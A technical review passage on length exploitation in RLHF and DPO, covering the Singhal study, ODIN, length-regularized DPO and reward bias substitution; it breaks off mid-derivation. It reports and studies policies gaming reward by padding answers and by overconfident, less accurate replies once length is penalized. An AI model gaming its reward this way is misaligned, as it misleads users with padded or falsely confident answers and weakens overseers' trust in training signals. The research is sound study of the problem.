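# Training fixes for length exploitation in RLHF and DPO

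## How preference training came to reward length: the study by Singhal and colleagues

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that can already write fluent answers and adjust it toward the answers that people, or AI models standing in for people, prefer. This tends to make models more helpful but also wordier. Some of the added length is useful to the reader, but some of it raises the model's score without making the answer correspondingly better. This is called length exploitation.

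The classical method is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts from an SFT model (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), which has learned to imitate example answers. For each prompt, someone compares two answers and marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. Thousands of these preference pairs train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of one answer winning is a logistic function σ of the difference between the two rewards. The loss on each pair is

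−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

This loss doesn't depend on why the preferred answer won. If longer answers win more than half the time, scoring them higher is one way to lower it.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. Classical RLHF usually uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), which maximizes the average reward minus β times a KL penalty. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model. This keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

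Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The ideal policy under the KL-penalized objective has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( policy probability of y / reference probability of y ) + a term that depends only on x.

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The remainder is the implicit reward, which DPO substitutes into the loss above to train the policy directly on preference pairs. DPO is still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a training recipe with a DPO stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

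Length also distorts testing. Developers often measure a chat model by its win rate, as decided by an AI judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 scored from 22.9% to 64.3% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, depending on whether the prompt asked it to be concise or detailed. To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then predicted the verdicts again with the length term set to zero. With this correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

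How much current judges need the correction seems to depend on the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on ordinary answer pairs under a single rubric and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favored the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one.

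Extra length can also make an answer better. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy (both examples are from *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, by Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025). A good fix would therefore remove only the reward for length that doesn't improve the answer.

### How much of the gain is length

Earlier papers had noticed outputs growing under RLHF and had mostly dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement was length in the first place. They trained Llama-7B, a small model that is now very old, on three datasets that differ in task and in where the preference labels come from:

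- WebGPT has 19,600 examples of long-form question answering, with labels from human raters.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies. A model wrote both replies under contrasting instructions, for instance with a request for unhelpful output added to one prompt, so the labels come from the instructions themselves.

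PPO lengthened the average answer on all three datasets, from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. One sample question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model gave the same explanation, then added discomfort, the danger of falling, sleeping positions, medical conditions and medication, and ended with the claim that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

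Reward rose as well, and reward correlated strongly with length, so the question was whether PPO had done anything for the reward besides writing more. The measure that Singhal and colleagues devised for this is non-length reward gain. It works as follows:

1. Sort the answers of the SFT model and of the PPO model into buckets by length, each 20 tokens wide.
2. Within each bucket, subtract the SFT model's average reward from the PPO model's average reward.
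3. Average these differences over all buckets, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both models together.

If SFT answers of 100 to 119 tokens average a reward of 0.10 and PPO answers of the same length average 0.15, that bucket contributes a gain of 0.05. Length can account for that gain only through the small variation within the bucket. The calculation excludes any reward the policy gained by moving from short buckets to long ones. Dividing the result by the total reward gain gives the share that does not come from length.

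The non-length gain was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT (0.02 out of 0.82), 27% on RLCD (0.25 out of 0.94), and 53% on Stack (0.48 out of 0.89).

The WebGPT figure is a little unreliable because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held answers from both models. The same was true on Stack, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on PPO runs with a heavier KL penalty. The shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, which changes the size of the effect on WebGPT but barely changes the overall conclusion. Stack probably looks better than it should, because its SFT answers were already close to the maximum length the experiment allowed, and PPO had little room to gain reward by lengthening them.

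Another limit of the measure is that it attributes to length all reward gained alongside it, including reward for content that needed the space. For example, one WebGPT prompt asks which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The SFT model picked paper and plastic cups, while the PPO model correctly picked iron and aluminum nails and explained at length why the other options fail. The remaining 98% on WebGPT is therefore best read as an upper bound on length exploitation, and the true amount could be much lower.

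### A reward for nothing but length

A second experiment approached the problem from the other side. Singhal and colleagues threw out the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that ignored the content of the answer:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. The reward is 1 when the answer is exactly L tokens long and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. With a target of 156, for example, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of about 0.64.

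Singhal and colleagues compared models using AlpacaFarm, a simulation in which a panel of AI annotators built on OpenAI models picks the better of two answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy beat the SFT model 56% of the time, while standard PPO with a learned reward model beat it 58% of the time. The length-only policy's win rate over the SFT model was 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, compared with 63% and 58% for standard PPO.

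Two control runs indicate that a bias toward longer answers in the judges does not fully explain these results. Such a bias was possible, since the win rates were raw judgments from 2023 models with no length control, and Singhal and colleagues warned that the metric might be biased. In the first control, the SFT model wrote eight answers to each prompt and the experimenters kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy won 56% with 118 tokens. In the second control, the experimenters ran the length-only reward without a KL penalty. On RLCD, this increased answer length from 98 to 163 tokens but reduced the win rate from 64% to 51%.

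So the length-only policy had learned something besides length. Singhal and colleagues guess that the KL penalty explains this. Repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model and therefore heavily penalized, so more descriptive writing would reach the target length with a smaller penalty. They did not test this directly. If they are right, pushing a model toward longer answers while holding it close to its starting point can improve the answers somewhat, and some of the reward for length in ordinary RLHF reflects real improvement.

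Either way, the result weakens the case for the reward models of the time. Researchers had treated a win over the SFT model as the standard evidence that a reward model had captured human preferences, but a formula based only on length also produced such a win.

### Seven attempted fixes

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the growth, first by changing PPO while keeping the reward model the same. They tripled the coefficient on the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. They added a length penalty of (1 − length / N) × s to the reward, where N is a length limit and s is a running standard deviation of the rewards, so that answers over the limit lose reward. They omitted long outputs by replacing any sampled answer above a length threshold with another from the batch, so that no update could encourage the long answer. They also tried reward scaling, a general method for stabilizing training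 that subtracts a running mean from the rewards and divides by a running standard deviation, and does not take length into account.

The other three fixes changed the reward model's training data. Length balancing discards preference pairs until the length differences are symmetric, so that, for example, the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer as often as it is about 20 tokens shorter. Data augmentation adds artificial pairs in which a prompt's rejected answer is preferred over a good answer to an unrelated prompt, to make the reward depend more on whether an answer fits the prompt. Confidence-based truncation trains a reward model, measures how confidently it ranks each training pair, and then trains a new model on the roughly half of the pairs ranked with the least confidence.

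The table gives the average answer length in tokens, followed by how often the AI judges preferred the result to standard PPO. A dash means the study has no result, which for the changes to PPO is because reward failed to rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
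| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Omitting long outputs | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length balancing | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Data augmentation | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Confidence-based truncation | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

The changes to PPO often shortened answers, but every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model and earned less reward than standard PPO. The two most direct measures, penalizing length and omitting long outputs, broke training on two of the three datasets. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the available reward came from length. When Singhal and colleagues repeated the bucket analysis on these runs, they found that length dominated about as much as before, so the policy was optimizing less but still mostly for length.

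On WebGPT, PPO with reward scaling produced answers little more than half as long as those from standard PPO, and the judges split almost evenly between the two. The extra hundred tokens per answer seem to have made almost no difference to the judges, even though they may have favored longer answers.

The length penalty remains popular, but a recent experiment found a side effect that Singhal and colleagues did not look for. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a current reward model with GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. Answers got shorter, but the model also began to express too much confidence, and its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while holding steady on multiple-choice ones. Neither change appeared without the penalty, which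 suggests that the penalty caused them. They interpret this as optimization shifting from one way of earning reward to another that correlates with it.

The fixes to the reward model gave the best single result and also the most confusing ones. Balancing on Stack produced answers of 148 tokens, against 257 for standard PPO and 203 for the SFT model, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. So a 7B model trained with PPO could improve without writing more, given the right preference data. But balancing worked much less well on RLCD. It cut the correlation between reward and length across eight answers to the same prompt from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD.

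On WebGPT, balancing did remove the correlation (0.72 to −0.13), but the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so it had learned little besides length. Bu and colleagues later repeated the test on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B and found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 62% to 59%, as the correlation fell from 0.51 to −0.11. They also sorted the test pairs by the relative lengths of the two answers. Errors on the pairs they call length-sensitive, where length plays a legitimate role, rose from 19% to 44%, while errors on the rest fell from 64% to 37%. Some of this is unavoidable, since a reward model that ignores length loses the correct predictions it made from length, whether or not length was a legitimate reason for them. But the policy trained with the balanced reward model also did worse. It wrote 125 tokens on average, well below the SFT model's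 198, and lost to the policy from the unbalanced reward model in 45% of comparisons while winning 25%. The judge was GPT-4o, which Soumik found to be nearly indifferent to padding, so a bias toward long answers does not easily explain the loss.

Data augmentation was the only one of the three methods that reduced the correlation between reward and length on every dataset without reducing accuracy. Yet the policies trained with it wrote answers as long as standard PPO's on Stack and longer ones on RLCD (112 tokens against 94). Evidently, PPO can still raise reward by writing longer answers when the correlation is around 0.4, and a lower correlation on a test set of answers is fairly weak evidence of how a policy will behave when it optimizes against the reward model.

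### A few easy pairs

PPO does not seem to be what makes answers longer. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer, its scores correlated negatively with length and PPO did not lengthen the answers. DPO, which has no PPO stage, made answers longer on all three datasets. The size of the reward model did not explain much either, since increasing it from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly. Far better reward models exist now, and length still biases their scores, though Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that several of the newer ones wrongly penalize verbosity.

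The length imbalance in the preference data, the most obvious remaining explanation, is surprisingly mild. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. WebGPT has the weakest imbalance of the three, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation with length and its policy had the smallest non-length gain. Something in the training must therefore have amplified the weak length signal in the data.

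Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data). From the second epoch on, they recorded the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one for every training pair, a difference they call the model's confidence. It stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward model never really learned to tell those answers apart, and only a small set of pairs produced strong predictions. When they grouped pairs by confidence, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer rose almost in proportion to confidence. When the model strongly favored one answer, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred answer in the data. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

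Their explanation is that reward models learn mostly from a few easy pairs in which the preference follows length, and then apply that preference to everything they score. This fits the failure of balancing on RLCD, because evening out the lengths doesn't make the hard pairs easier to learn. The evidence is correlational, though, and confidence-based truncation, a rough test of the explanation, gave mixed results. Training on the low-confidence pairs reduced the correlation with length from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and accuracy fell on every dataset. If the easy pairs were the whole source of the bias, leaving them out should have reduced it more. In the appendix, Singhal and colleagues allow for this by interpreting a strong length bias as a symptom of reward models that cannot find clear features in most of their training data.

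## ODIN: a reward model with separate scores for quality and length

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length signal from the preference data, but reward models trained on the balanced data were less accurate. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model instead of the data. Its reward model gives every answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. Training on the preference pairs uses both scores, but reinforcement learning uses only the quality score.

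### Two scores from the same features

An ordinary reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long vector of features, h, and multiplies it by a vector of learned weights to get a single number. ODIN has two weight vectors, W_Q and W_L, and so produces two numbers:

r_Q = W_Q · h (quality) and r_L = W_L · h (length).

Training starts from the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to their sum:

ranking loss = −log σ( [r_Q + r_L](preferred) − [r_Q + r_L](rejected) ).

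This loss depends only on the sum, so it gives the model no reason to put length in one score and quality in the other. A second term does that:

length loss = | ρ(r_Q, length) | − ρ(r_L, length).

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect positive one. Without the absolute value, training could lower the loss further by giving short answers higher quality scores.

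A third term, the orthogonality loss | W_Q · W_L |, is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles. It encourages the model to represent quality and length in separate parts of its features.

These terms have a trivial solution. If W_Q shrinks to zero, every answer gets a quality score of zero, which has no correlation with length and no overlap with W_L, and the length score does all the ranking. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalization, which treats the direction of a weight vector separately from its size, to both vectors. The full loss is

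ranking loss + λ_L × (length loss on preferred answers + length loss on rejected answers) + λ_O × orthogonality loss,

with both λ values set to 1.

Suppose annotators preferred an answer of 120 tokens to one of 300. The short answer has a quality score r_Q of 1.2 and a length score r_L of 0.2, and the long answer has 0.9 and 1.0. The totals are 1.4 and 1.9, so the model ranks the pair wrongly and the ranking loss is 0.97. Training has to raise the short answer's total relative to the long one's. Because the length loss keeps r_L correlated with length, most of that change has to come from r_Q.

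Suppose instead that the long answer won and was also 0.3 ahead on quality. The length score would add another 0.8 to its lead, the loss would be only 0.29, and the push on the quality score would be about 40% as strong as before. Pairs whose winner the length score already predicts therefore change the quality score less. This directly addresses the problem that Singhal and colleagues suspected, that a few easy pairs train the reward model to favor length.

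After training the reward model, Chen and colleagues discard r_L. In the first example, reinforcement learning would use only the quality scores, 1.2 and 0.9, and would favor the short answer.

### Comparing policies at the same length

The reward model and the policy both started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. The preprint of *ODIN* (2024) lists 22,065 preference pairs for the reward model and 7,494 prompts for reinforcement learning. All of them come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The table compares the reward models on held-out pairs, and its last two columns split the accuracy by whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

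| | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Full ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN removed almost all of the correlation, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Rank correlations, which also detect nonlinear relationships, fell to about zero too, although the loss didn't target them. The orthogonality loss made little difference to these figures, but Chen and colleagues found that it led to better policies.

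They then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares the reward of each sampled answer with the reward of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token. GPT-4 compared the results with Vicuna-7B's own answers to 300 open-ended prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The measure was a win score:

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons.

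A policy that wins 50% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties the rest scores 70.

Since GPT-4 might favor long answers, Chen and colleagues plotted win score against average length for many training runs and compared the best score that each method reached at each length. To make the comparison fair, they also extensively tuned training with the ordinary reward model. Besides the usual settings, they tried reward clipping, which keeps the reward between a fixed minimum and maximum, and a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. Some clipping thresholds helped, but a very tight one stopped ReMax from learning much. The length penalty improved both algorithms' results. A heavier KL penalty shortened answers, but mostly by keeping the policy close to where it started. They found no simple rule for choosing all these settings together.

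ODIN beat the tuned baselines at every average length from 210 tokens up, with both algorithms (Vicuna-7B itself averages 220). If anything, the setup favored the baselines. They had a larger search budget, and because the comparison keeps only the best runs, extra runs give a method more chances of a lucky result.

One sample prompt is a request to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that this is incorrect and the sum is 8. The policy trained with PPO and a length penalty gave the same correction in 69 tokens, then repeated it, said it was glad to have helped and offered further assistance.

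In a small human study, eight college students compared answers from ODIN policies with answers of about the same average length from length-penalty policies, using 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN in all five comparisons, by the widest margin at 260 tokens, the longest average length tested. Because the average lengths were so close, a simple preference for longer or shorter answers can't easily explain the results. The guidelines also asked the students to value brevity, which could have affected their choices if one method's answers were more repetitive at the same length, but that would be a real difference in quality.

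Two later attempts to reproduce ODIN's advantage failed, though neither is conclusive. Bu and colleagues re-implemented ODIN on WebGPT, and its policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary PPO policy and lost 31%, according to Lamparth and colleagues. They compared the policies after the same amount of training rather than at the same length, and the ODIN policy averaged 206 tokens against 261 for PPO. Nearly tying with a fifth fewer tokens is arguably a good result. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN on a 3B model, against 19.0% for the ordinary reward model. Their ODIN policy also did worse than the SFT model it started from, which scored 17.0%, so the training run itself may have failed.

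Discarding the length score also removes the reward for length on prompts that call for a long answer. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, a two-score model of this kind made more than twice as many errors on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Their method, ALBM, adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261. This result comes from a single run without error bars, but it suggests that ODIN discards some useful information.

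### Zero correlation can still favor the longer answer

ODIN's weakest results are in the last column of the table. When annotators preferred the shorter answer, the quality score matched their preference only 45.4% of the time, which is better than the ordinary reward model's 39.3% but still worse than chance. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Combining these figures shows that the ordinary reward model scores the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs. ODIN's quality score still does so in about 73%, even though its correlation with length is practically zero.

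A likely explanation is that ODIN removes the wrong correlation, though this is an inference from the formulas that Chen and colleagues did not test. Its length loss pools answers to many prompts, while a preference depends on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with quality scores of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length across all four answers is zero, but on both prompts the longer answer scores one point higher, so a policy could gain that point by writing more.

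ODIN could easily miss a pattern like this. It calculates one correlation over the preferred answers in a batch and another over the rejected ones, so the two answers in a pair normally end up in separate calculations.

Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of gap in the post-hoc calibration of Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a large set of answers and subtracts the curve from the scores. In their test, a small model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the answer it scored highest. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The average size of the correlation within prompts, the one that matters when a reward model picks among answers to one prompt, rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the four newer reward models went from favoring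 longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

The effect on quality was mixed. Length-controlled win rates rose for two reward models' picks, fell for two others and hardly changed for one, all by less than two points. The largest loss was on math problems, where one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9% correct.

A method by Fein and colleagues did better in the same test. It finds the direction in the reward model's features that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. On AlpacaEval, the correlation within prompts moved toward zero for all five reward models. The corrected models' picks were better than the originals for four of them, but for the fifth they won only 46.2% of comparisons. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent test. Still, it makes sense that a correction estimated within prompts works better within prompts.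 Lamparth and colleagues did not include ODIN in this experiment, so it is still unknown how much its quality score depends on length within prompts.

### Reward bias substitution

A more serious criticism applies even to a reward model that has completely lost its length bias. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can lead the policy to exploit another, a problem they call reward bias substitution. Their main evidence is the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier, which used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average.

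With the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on the open-ended TriviaQA questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence may have risen because hedges take up tokens and reward models tend to score them lower, so training for brevity removes them first.

This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the model had begun to refuse more questions or whether confidence had become a larger part of its reward. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for final accuracy across four training runs is 0.29 to 0.52. A penalty on every token is cruder than ODIN, so the experiment shows that substitution can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens with better methods.

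They also prove that the usual tests of a reward model can't rule it out. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp( reward / β ).

The result therefore depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. A simplified version of their proof has two features, length and expressed confidence. Under the reference policy, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is k. Suppose debiasing has removed length from the reward, so the reward equals confidence. The optimized policy raises average confidence by 1/β and average length by k/β. If confident answers tend to be longer under the reference policy (k is positive), answers get longer even though the reward gives length no weight. If k is negative, they get shorter. k cannot be estimated from a fixed set of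 test answers, because it describes the answers that the reference policy writes.

The full theorem constructs four reference policies that produce four different outcomes from the same debiased reward model:

- quality improves and no other bias changes
- quality improves but another bias changes too
- another bias changes and quality does not improve
- quality falls without any change in another bias.

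Every measurement on the fixed test set gives the same result in all four cases, so researchers could not use the test set to tell the cases apart even if they knew the true quality of each test answer. They can tell them apart by measuring the trained policies' own answers, if they can measure true quality and know which other biases to look for.

ODIN's near-zero correlation on held-out pairs is the kind of result that the theorem covers. Its policy comparisons are stronger evidence because they use answers that the trained policies generated. But Chen and colleagues measured only win score, length and a few benchmarks, and did not look for changes in confidence or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

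Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that had measured everything needed to rule out substitution. They put ODIN among the twelve that came closest. These twelve improved the policy but left possible side effects unmeasured. Length-regularized DPO is among the five with direct evidence of failure, because its win rate fell in one summarization setting. They classified ODIN from published results, without retraining it. Their standard is also very demanding, since it requires a list of every irrelevant feature that a policy might exploit. The survey is better evidence that researchers rarely check for side effects than that most of these methods have them.

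### Correcting more than length

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is one of several newer methods that try to correct multiple biases at once. It edits a finished reward model without retraining it. The method learns which directions in the model's features correspond to attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, then reduces the weight that the final layer gives to the attributes with the most influence on a new set of answers. On RM-Bench-Hard, a test in which the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one, this raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with one of the edited models, and an AI judge found less needless verbosity and less sycophancy at similar quality. This policy result is closer to what the theorem requires than a test-set score alone.

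Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the preference data to reduce a 9B reward model's reliance on style. They estimated how changing each pair's weight would affect the model's errors on different parts of RM-Bench, used those estimates to choose new weights, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard pairs but fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, where the better answer is also longer or more formatted. They traced much of the loss to harmless requests that a model should answer. The new weights had reduced the influence of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model had less training signal favoring helpful answers over refusals.

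## Length-regularized DPO: a length term in the loss

ODIN can discard its length score because it trains a separate reward model. DPO has no such model, so a correction for length has to go into the loss that trains the policy. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) derived one in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, after finding that DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average as either the preferred or the rejected answers in their training data. A lower β made the models' answers longer still. The preferred answers in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 versus 35.2 in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries.

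The formula for the ideal policy divides the reward by β, so a small β magnifies the effect of small rewards. If the reward for length is only 0.001 per token, an extra 100 tokens multiplies an answer's odds by 1.2 at β = 0.5, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.05.

### Deriving the length term

Park and colleagues start from the KL-penalized objective of classical RLHF and subtract α × length from the reward, where α sets the price of a token. The derivation then follows that of ordinary DPO:

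1. The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to reference probability × exp( (r(x, y) − α × length) / β ).
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β × log( policy probability / reference probability ) + α × length + a term that depends only on x.
3. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the last term.

Writing R for β times the log-ratio, the loss on each pair is

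−log σ( R(preferred) − R(rejected) + α × (preferred length − rejected length) ).

The length penalty enters the loss with a plus sign because the length term accounts for part of the annotators' preference for a longer answer, which leaves less for the policy to learn. The term serves the same purpose as ODIN's length score, but its weight is fixed in advance.

Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−z), where z is everything inside the logistic function. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If α is 0.01 and the two answers differ by 50 tokens, the length term makes z 0.5 when the preferred answer is longer, which lowers the weight to 0.38, and −0.5 when it is shorter, which raises the weight to 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

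The first step of the derivation also implies that the ideal regularized policy is the ideal DPO policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(−α/β) for every token, then rescaled. Park and colleagues do not discuss this. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each extra token lowers an answer's probability by about 10% before rescaling, and halving β roughly doubles that reduction. Two answers of equal length keep the same relative probabilities, so in theory the length term changes how long the answers are but not which answer of a given length is more likely. Any improvement at a given length has to come from the course of training, which in practice stops well short of the ideal policy.

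### Experiments at matched length

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small, old model, on both datasets with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Each policy answered 256 held-out prompts, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

At the same β, the length term made answers much shorter. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tended to rate longer answers higher, a similar win rate with shorter answers is a fairly good result. If the TL;DR drop is the one Lamparth and colleagues counted as a failure, their evidence is weak.

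The largest gains appeared between policies whose answers were of similar length. Regularized policies trained with a low β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on TL;DR. But the policies also differed in β. The ordinary policy stayed brief because a strong KL penalty held it close to the SFT model, which also limited what it could learn. The comparison therefore shows that a length term is a better way to keep answers short than a high β, but not how much the term improves quality when β is fixed.

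Anyone repeating these experiments should be careful with α, because the paper gives inconsistent values. For TL;DR, the discussion of win rates lists 0.2 and 0.5, but the length comparison uses 0.05 and the appendix plots use 0.02 and 0.05. The smaller values are almost certainly correct. At α = 0.5, a 20-token difference would add 10 inside the logistic function, so at the start of training the policy would learn practically nothing from pairs where the longer answer won. For dialogue, most experiments use 0.005 or 0.01, but the text gives 0.1 for one training run and the sample answers list 0.05. The text also mentions a β of 0.01, which is not among the tested values and is probably a misprint for 0.1.

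Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that DPO reached its best performance on the dialogue data within a few hundred steps and then stopped improving. To investigate this, Park and colleagues trained for two epochs with and without the length term (the run listed at α = 0.1). Ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularized policy barely lengthened its answers and improved steadily. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

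They suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer responses, which the judge also prefers, and then fails to learn subtler features of the data. Singhal and colleagues similarly blamed easy pairs for length bias in reward models. Their suspicion would also explain how the length term could improve quality throughout training, although the evidence is a single pair of runs.

The effect was much smaller when Phi-2, a 2.7B model, was trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labeled preference pairs. DPO lengthened answers from 252 to 276 tokens, and the length term brought them down only to 269. The score on MT-Bench, a set of questions that an AI judge grades out of 10, hardly changed (6.48 to 6.50).

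Shorter answers were not always accurate. In one dialogue, the user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul truck. The ordinary DPO policy gave a rambling answer about gas stations, driver's manuals and plastic packaging. The regularized policy gave a two-sentence answer, and both sentences included an apparently invented requirement of 2.5 years' driving experience. GPT-4 still preferred this answer to the one in the dataset.

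### Two explanations for the growth

In classical RLHF, the reward model scores new answers throughout training and can be inaccurate on those unlike its training data. DPO uses only a fixed dataset, but Park and colleagues argue that it has a similar problem. They computed the implicit reward for answers in the dataset and for answers written by the trained policies. On the dataset, the reward had little or no correlation with length, or a negative one when α was high. On the policies' own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward. They attribute this to an implicit reward that fits the training data but favors length outside it, which leads the policy to write longer answers.

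The length term does not remove this pattern, which appeared at every α that Park and colleagues tested. Some of the correlation probably comes from how the implicit reward is calculated, though they did not check this. The implicit reward is β times the sum of the log-ratios for each token. When the policy writes the answer, it tends to pick tokens that are more probable under its own distribution than under the reference model's, so the average log-ratio is positive and the sum tends to grow with length. If the average is 0.05 and β is 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 200 tokens scores 1.0, even if the policy has no preference for long answers. Answers in the dataset come from other writers, so their log-ratios need not be positive on average. The 30–46% is therefore weaker evidence for the out-of-distribution explanation than it appears, and the remaining correlation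 does not mean that the length term failed.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame DPO's gradient instead. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers usually have much lower probabilities. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that

gradient for preferred / gradient for rejected = probability of rejected / probability of preferred

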